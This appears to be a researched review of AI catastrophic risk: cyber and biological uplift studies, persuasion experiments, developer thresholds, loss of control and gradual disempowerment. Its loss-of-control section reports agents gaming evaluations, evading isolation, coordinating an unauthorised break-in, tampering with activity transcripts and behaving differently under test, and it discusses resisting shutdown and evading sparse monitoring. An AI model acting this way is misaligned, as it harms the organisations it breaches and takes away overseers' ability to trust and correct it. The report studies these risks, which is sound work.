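After the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, also allows for no effect or a lower chance of success. The estimate almost exactly matches the improvement from 50% to 70% in the invented example. If that gain applied separately to each of three tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing them all. Their estimate for the three core tasks was only 1.32, so the gains do not seem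 to compound this way, perhaps because the same few able people passed every task with or without AI.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence that they had none. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The results are also hard to apply to a real attacker, who would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied, but could take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial, though the trial's funders had no authority over the design.

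### Simulated network attacks

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests this on "ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

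That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

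Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats to the test results. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one important security feature for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems sooner than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could improve them.

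The test covered the middle of the attack chain, but a real attacker also has to get into the network and avoid being caught. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 52% on evading detection, barely changed from Sol's 51%. Progress in the middle of the chain was much faster.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy does not directly measure uplift. But for someone who couldn't attack such a network without help, the uplift on these steps would be close to the model's own success rate. An expert would mainly save time and money, and could attack more targets.

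### Persuasion

Persuasion is a step in many crimes, from fraud to stealing an employee's password. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text chat with a human or AI persuader. Compared with a neutral chat, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points more, and AI moved them by about 13 points more.

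Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. Slowing the AI to human typing speed and shortening its messages removed its advantage over the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that the AI's advantage came from the number of claims it made, which was about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

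In another experiment, participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and humans' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters a lot to someone trying to change a country's politics but hardly at all to a fraudster, who has to convince the victim only once. Both would still have to get people to talk to them, whereas the researchers recruited volunteers, whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. Persuasion alone is unlikely to cause a sudden catastrophe, but it could provide a missing step in a larger attack.

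### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic define levels of dangerous capability in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions each model needs. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, or if it can invent and carry out complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. In September it classed Astra as Critical.

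The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework rated a model High for biology if it gave people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model was rated Critical if it helped an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or completed the whole process without people. OpenAI first treated a product as High in July 2025, as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic's policy at that time had no equivalent formal threshold for cyberattacks.

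"Reached" is therefore ambiguous. In several of these cases, the developer could no longer show that the model was safe enough, but had not shown that it was dangerous. The models that Hong and colleagues gave their novices included some from the Opus 4 series, and the novices did no better overall. The trial had too little statistical power to prove Anthropic's precaution unnecessary, but it does not support the idea that the model gave novices the skills of a virologist.

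Outsiders have checked the cyber claims more thoroughly than the biological ones. AISI's test supports the second of OpenAI's conditions, at least in a simulation. Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These findings may not conflict, because there is no agreed threshold for calling a network "hardened". Neither shows that the model can break into many real critical systems. Outside testing also carries its own risks. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents went beyond their instructions, and that it had resumed most testing by October.

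Developers can gain from exaggerating a model's danger as well as from playing it down, since saying a model is too powerful to release advertises its abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' complaint that Anthropic had oversold Mythos Preview, given that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Even if the sceptics are right, a rival model with the same abilities makes Anthropic's claim less remarkable but does not make either model safer.

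### Compared with existing tools

A chatbot that repeats what is in a library book gives an attacker very little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging models by marginal risk, the risk they add to what people could already do. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

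1. specify the threat
2. work out the existing risk without open models
3. examine the existing defences
4. look for evidence that the models add risk
5. assess how hard it is to defend against the added risk
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

Kapoor and colleagues found that research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was too thin to establish how much risk open models added. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes much the same criticism of most evaluations. The biology trial is a reasonably good measure of what AI adds, because its control group had the internet. AISI's range tests compare AI models with each other, so they don't show what a criminal with ordinary hacking tools could have done.

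The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and that the AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The tools did make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The lack of new abilities supports the sceptics, although lower cost is still a kind of uplift because attackers can afford more attempts. The Astra models also devised new techniques in Zero Energy, so attackers may not be limited to old weaknesses for long.

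A weakness of marginal risk is that the baseline moves. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 15% over the one before, every release looks tolerable, yet together they quadruple the chance. OpenAI's biological threshold avoided this by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is better for measuring the total danger, but a moving one is more useful when deciding whether withholding a particular model would help. Withholding a model may not help for long. AISI found in 2025 that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. It later measured a smaller gap, though it did not assume that open models would match the most recent jumps in capability as quickly.

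### Practical skill and defence

Biologists often argue that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no text can teach. The trial gives them some support, as both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard for this reason, was fairly easy even without AI. In one of the harder tasks, the models often gave participants wrong answers, which better models could correct even if participants' manual skill stayed the same. Trained scientists also differ from novices because they can spot a wrong answer and may need help with only one step. None of this shows that the bottleneck has gone, but it may not be where people assumed.

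Defenders can use the same systems. AISI used frontier models to search its own cloud systems and found flaws that it could then fix. Fixing a flaw protects against every attacker, human or machine, who might have exploited it, so defenders could eventually have the advantage in software.

Cyber defence depends on people fixing vulnerabilities. Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to deal with them within hours, and acknowledged that none of his advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* describes default passwords and exposed systems as still common problems. Some old industrial equipment is also difficult to patch, and attackers can look for the organisations that are slowest to fix their systems. Biological defence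 is slower still, because a vaccine takes months to test, manufacture and distribute even if AI designs it in a day, while a software company can send out a fix overnight.

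## Loss of human control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Unlike misuse, it does not require somebody who wants to do harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the scenarios people usually discuss require a system to have abilities that could undermine human control and to use them, either because somebody designed it to do so or because a technical fault makes it behave in ways nobody intended.

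The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that losing control of a system need not be catastrophic. Computer worms have spread beyond anyone's control for decades, causing some damage but no catastrophe. The case for treating loss of control as a catastrophic hazard rests on how bad the worst outcome could be. Many of the AI researchers cited in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) think the worst outcome could be human extinction, though opinions vary on how likely people are to lose control.

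### Why a system might resist correction

The argument starts from systems that pursue goals over long tasks. To count as pursuing a goal, a system only has to use a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards an objective, according to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. A chess program plans this way on a board, while an agent with a week-long software job does so on real computers, where its plans may involve passwords, budgets and other people.

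Companies have an incentive to build such agents because customers will pay more for work they don't have to supervise. Developers have invested heavily in agents, though Carlsmith had earlier allowed that collections of narrow tools might do most jobs just as well. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

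Training does not guarantee that a system will have the goal its developer intended. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues explain in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that the reward signal usually fails to capture everything developers want, so a system can learn to satisfy the signal instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did something like this when it extracted hidden answers from METR's tests. Training data also cannot cover every situation. For example, an agent trained only on computers where it is allowed to open every file it can access has no chance to learn that some accessible files may be off limits.

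Testing often catches such faults, but Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them, so a good result is less reassuring.

A slightly wrong goal would normally produce slightly wrong work, but it can become dangerous in a system that plans far enough ahead. Many different goals are easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and a system cannot reach any of them once it is switched off. Such a system may therefore acquire resources and avoid shutdown even when its goal is mundane. It could do this without hating people or having a survival instinct. Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct the goal. Carlsmith remarks that a program built to lose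 at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

This step is easy to overstate. An agent that fixes one bug and stops has nothing to gain from controlling a data centre. Carlsmith similarly argues that deception benefits a system only if it has something to gain from being released. Nobody knows how many future systems will have such long-term objectives.

Lastly, people would have to fail to correct the system. Operators who notice a misbehaving system can normally switch it off and retrain it. Bengio and colleagues describe how a sufficiently capable system might prevent this by copying itself across servers around the world, acquiring money, influencing decision-makers, or planting security flaws in the software that banks and governments use. They add that people may lose control even if the system does none of this. Companies and armies may hand over important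 decisions themselves if checking an AI's decisions is expensive and their competitors have stopped doing it.

Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but, as Carlsmith puts it, it isn't *trying* to spread. This is an important limit on the comparison with nuclear plants. Engineers can calculate the pressure a containment building has to withstand, whereas a power-seeking AI could search for weaknesses in its safeguards. On the other hand, people start out controlling the data centres, the electricity and the law, and they can use other AI systems to help them. Carlsmith does not think a power-seeking system would necessarily win. He finds it plausible that failures would get steadily worse but that people would contain them and respond with recalls, regulations and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors.

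### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table shows his original figures and what happens if a reader halves or doubles two of them.

| Premise | Original | Two halved | Two doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build highly capable systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 65% | 65% |
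| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
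| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.3%** | **21%** |

Someone who expects testing to catch most unsafe systems and people to contain the rest might halve the probabilities of the third and fifth premises, while a pessimist might double them. Neither would be obviously unreasonable, but their final estimates would differ by a factor of sixteen. In Carlsmith's tests, the final estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, he raised it to more than 10%.

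His report is mainly about the disempowerment of humanity, but a legislator may care more about the fourth premise. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives 13.5%, his implied probability that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Damage of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, even if AI did not disempower humanity as a whole.

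Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, disputes the first premise. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, a system with all of a person's abilities may be a long way off. But Carlsmith's premise requires only that a system outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. AI has already beaten champion debaters at persuasion in text. LeCun's doubts also concern language models in particular, and there is plenty of time before 2070 to develop another design. Raising the probability of the first premise to 95% and leaving Carlsmith's other estimates unchanged gives an overall probability of 7.5%.

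Multiplying estimates like these has well-known problems, several of which Carlsmith lists himself. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat connected events as independent. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps lowers the result. Ten steps estimated at 90% each multiply to about 35%, even if every step is in fact nearly certain. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

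All of these problems tend to make the estimate too low. But a single overall guess tends to be too high, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to that answer, which may have influenced the result. The estimate is a poor forecast, but it is more useful for finding which premise two people disagree about.

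### Less time to correct mistakes

Carlsmith's hope that people will learn from smaller failures depends on having enough time. Somebody has to notice the fault, trace its cause and retrain the system, and a legislature may have to pass a law. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could leave much less time for this.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote the paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others, so the idea has support inside AI companies as well as among their critics.

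The calculation depends on a number, *r*, which measures the growth of the AI workforce relative to the rising difficulty of research. If *r* is below 1, progress gradually slows. At exactly 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI took over all AI research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. At that speed, if a legislature took two years to respond to an accident, AI would have advanced by 20 years' progress at today's pace before the new rules applied.

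Besides speed, misalignment is a danger. A misaligned system that helped build its successor could pass on its faults or sabotage the tests that would have revealed them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic accepts that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that AI is unlikely to improve itself rapidly, because good ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks hold up the whole process. Chan and colleagues take both points seriously. Fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have needed more and more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if those experiments have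 to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Training runs can also take three months or more, and more capable researchers could not simply skip them.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this dispute into a condition that companies could measure. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of ability. Progress in efficiency accelerates by itself, without any growth in human staff or computing power, if

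*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

Each letter is a percentage response to a 1% change:

- *a* is how much the pace of new improvements rises when existing efficiency rises by 1%
- *b* is how much AI capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%
- *c* is how much the pace of new improvements rises when AI capability rises by 1%

In traditional industries *a* has been well below 1, which expresses Thorstad's point about ideas mathematically. AI adds the second term. Suppose, using invented values, that *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so a burst of progress dies out. If better agents doubled *c* to 1.2, the total would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1, and progress would keep speeding up. Bottlenecks can later reduce *c*, so the acceleration may not last.

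Thorstad's objection is therefore a reason to think a sudden intelligence explosion is less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. It also doesn't refute the slower version of the argument, since misaligned systems could cause serious harm while improving at today's pace. People would have more time to respond in that case.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic uses its own models to rate its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing the work with only high-level human supervision. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase.

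OpenAI says its research organisation was by then using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Another OpenAI chart, which the software developer Willison (2026) describes on his blog, shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures measure how much the agents work, not how much they discover, so six agents running all day on a hopeless idea still count as six workdays of effort.

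METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, comes closer to measuring results. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and its internal AI systems are probably contributing to this.

Doubling the speed is a large change, but it may not be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require AI research to become at least 15% more productive with each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% and 4-fold at 15%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

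This is consistent with the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe, because they calculated it for a case where AI does all of the research, whereas the 9% comes from companies where people still do much of it. They agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it.

If AI did 26% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last few human jobs, which may include checking and approving the AI's work. There is already pressure to automate these jobs, since Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

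Those last jobs may be very hard to automate. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and cite several well-known researchers who think AI is picking only the low-hanging fruit. If those researchers are right, research could speed up for a while and then slow down once the easier problems are solved.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. A regulator could not tell whether the number is above 1 just by watching how fast models improve, because it can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid while it is below 1, for example when a company buys many more chips.

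Human review of AI agents is becoming sparse. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about 0.0001% of all agent activity. A low review rate is not a failing in itself, since banks don't have a person check every card payment either, but it means that safety depends almost entirely on the monitors, which are also AI systems. The people at the end of the process may not add much protection. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, participants chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring 86% of the time.

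### The incidents of 2026

Before 2026, most of the evidence about loss of control came from theory and laboratory tests. Then several developers' systems attacked real organisations without authorisation.

In July OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents joined the attack.

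The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers themselves. That goal is far more limited than taking over the world, but the behavior resembles the argument about power-seeking on a small scale, because the agents treated access to another company's systems as a means to a mundane objective. The attempt to alter a transcript also fits the argument, although it is weak evidence of any lasting aim to escape supervision.

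Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Misconfigured evaluations clearly contributed to the breaches, which makes them weaker evidence about the models' goals than the Hugging Face intrusion. A model in a faulty test may attack a real organisation while doing more or less what the test required.

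In September The New York Times reported that OpenAI's systems had meddled with US government websites, and the BBC has reported that an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian one. The targets reportedly included a Medicare portal. Pistillo and colleagues also cite press reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that Meta's AI hacked another. They class the year's incidents as "bounded" losses of control, meaning that people can contain them, though possibly at great cost. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models among the reasons for concern about AI escaping human control.

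### Security failures or misaligned goals

A sceptic can read all this as a series of ordinary security failures. Developers gave hacking tests to systems that are good at hacking, some of the tests had faulty boundaries, and the systems got out of them. Security engineers already know the remedies: isolating the test, limiting what the software may do, and watching the network. This reading fits the view that AI is a normal technology, and it explains Anthropic's breaches fairly well.

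Weak isolation made the Hugging Face intrusion possible, but it does not explain why hundreds of agents actively used the gap to coordinate an attack outside the scope of their task. Weak isolation and faulty goals are compatible explanations, since an attack can require both a gap and agents inclined to use it. Better isolation would help under either explanation. But if the goals are at fault, each more capable model will find gaps that the last one missed, and isolation alone will have to keep improving at the same pace.

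One way to tell the explanations apart is to see whether such incidents become rarer as companies tighten their security while their models improve. The early evidence is limited and not very encouraging. On 20 September, after OpenAI had already strengthened its controls, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other work with its most capable models.

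The incidents mostly support the early steps of the argument. They are good evidence that current systems can pursue unintended objectives over long tasks, cooperate with each other, and interfere with the records used to check on them. They are much weaker evidence that correction would fail against a more capable system. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had identified them, and the known damage is far below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Known break-ins are also rare relative to use, since a single company has tens of thousands of agents at work, although this count excludes any undetected break-ins.

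Incidents like these could even reduce the eventual risk. Carlsmith doubted his fourth premise partly because he expected a good number of "warning shots" before any disaster and thought that people might respond to them adequately. How well that works depends on how quickly people notice. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the intrusion began, which was soon enough this time. If AI research were moving ten times as fast, it would make as much progress in those nine days as it now makes in three months.

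## Gradual harm and the case for putting present harms first

Attacks and runaway agents cause harm through events that investigators can date and trace. AI could also do great harm without any such event, through a long series of changes that each look tolerable, or even welcome, to the people making them.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. In the decisive kind, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends humanity's prospects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the accumulative kind as a series of less severe disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. For example, after a cyberattack shuts down its power grid, a country may recover within a week if the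 public trusts the news and engineers still know how to run the grid by hand. If it has lost that trust and skill over the previous decade, the same attack could be ruinous, and an inquiry into the attack alone would miss most of the cause.

The harm may happen without a triggering event. People have influence over companies and governments partly because those institutions need their work. AI could remove that need and so weaken people's influence.

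### Workers lose bargaining power

A worker's bargaining power depends on what the employer can do without her. If a paralegal's work is worth $90,000 a year to a law firm that has no other way to get it done, the firm would pay up to that much to keep her. If an AI system can do the same work for $40,000, including the cost of checking it, the firm has no reason to pay her more than $40,000. She loses bargaining power even if the firm never dismisses her. A system that costs $150,000 wouldn't weaken her position, and one that helps her handle twice as many cases could raise her pay. The effect depends on whether AI substitutes for her or complements her, and at what price.

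*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money because firms need their work, and firms produce what people want because people can pay for it. If AI replaced most labour, both links would weaken.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not follow the pattern of earlier machines, which replaced workers who then moved to other jobs and ended up richer. Those machines automated narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, while AI may compete at nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would move into. This is a prediction about future systems, since current ones still lack judgment and reliability. But firms have reasons to develop such systems. They can copy a trained system cheaply,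 without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. They may also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which would leave fewer skilled people and make automation more necessary.

The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. GDP could still grow quickly. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

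### Institutions stop depending on citizens

Citizens control a government by voting, and also because it needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who ignores elections still has to keep enough of these people fed and cooperative. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could also use their money to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for citizens to vote for a remedy.

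This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think technical work on making AI obey its designers cannot solve the problem, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan to solve it.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. But these states still need millions of other people to work, so pensioners do not show what would happen in a state that needed hardly anyone to work. Oil-rich countries are a closer comparison. Some of their governments rely on oil revenue and ignore their citizens, but Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, remains one. Institutions that exist before the oil revenue arrives seem to matter a great deal.

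*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that their scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is questionable because mass unemployment would shrink the market for whatever AI produces and create millions of angry voters before their votes stopped counting. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that anyone who holds back will lose to competitors who don't. That explains why an individual firm would keep automating better than it explains why a government with an election to win would let it.

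### Power without cooperation

Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants, who can leak a plan or fail to carry it out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need in several ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that armies and ministries then adopt. Or a few officials could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking.

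AI could make illegal orders easier to carry out by replacing people who might refuse. In a hypothetical case where an order needs the cooperation of 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that all 20 comply is about 12%. If AI does 18 of the jobs and always complies, the chance rises to 81%. Real people's decisions are not independent, because they watch what their colleagues do. That often helps those who resist, since one refusal can encourage others.

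A coup is sudden, so in Kasirzadeh's terms it would be closer to a decisive risk. But the preparation may be gradual and innocent. An army that replaces drone pilots with software to save money also removes people who could have refused an order. The scenario also depends on AI surpassing top experts in fields that matter for seizing power, and current models look much closer to this in hacking than in commanding an army.

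### Employment of young workers

So far, only the labour argument has much data behind it, and most of the data concern young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

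Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it grew by about 4%.

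Firms seem to have cut young people's employment by hiring fewer of them, since they did not lose or dismiss them any faster. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it to assist their own work. This is roughly what we would expect if AI substituted for beginners and complemented experienced staff. It may be because language models learn from written material, which overlaps more with what graduates know than with what people learn on the job.

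But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for several of these differences. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
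| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. The smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI if the pandemic damaged the skills of a generation of graduates. But if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is closer. The payroll data can't show which figure is more accurate.

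The ADP results also may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The interval for the survey's estimate includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The survey is also imperfect, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

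Pay is a more direct test of bargaining power, and the evidence on pay gives the labour argument little support. Base pay has hardly diverged between exposed and unexposed jobs. Some effect may be hidden, because base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and employers are often slow to change salaries. Freelancers have no salary to protect them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT came out, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. A larger fall in earnings than in jobs is consistent with weaker bargaining power, though the study covers one small market and a very early period. The same report cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment.

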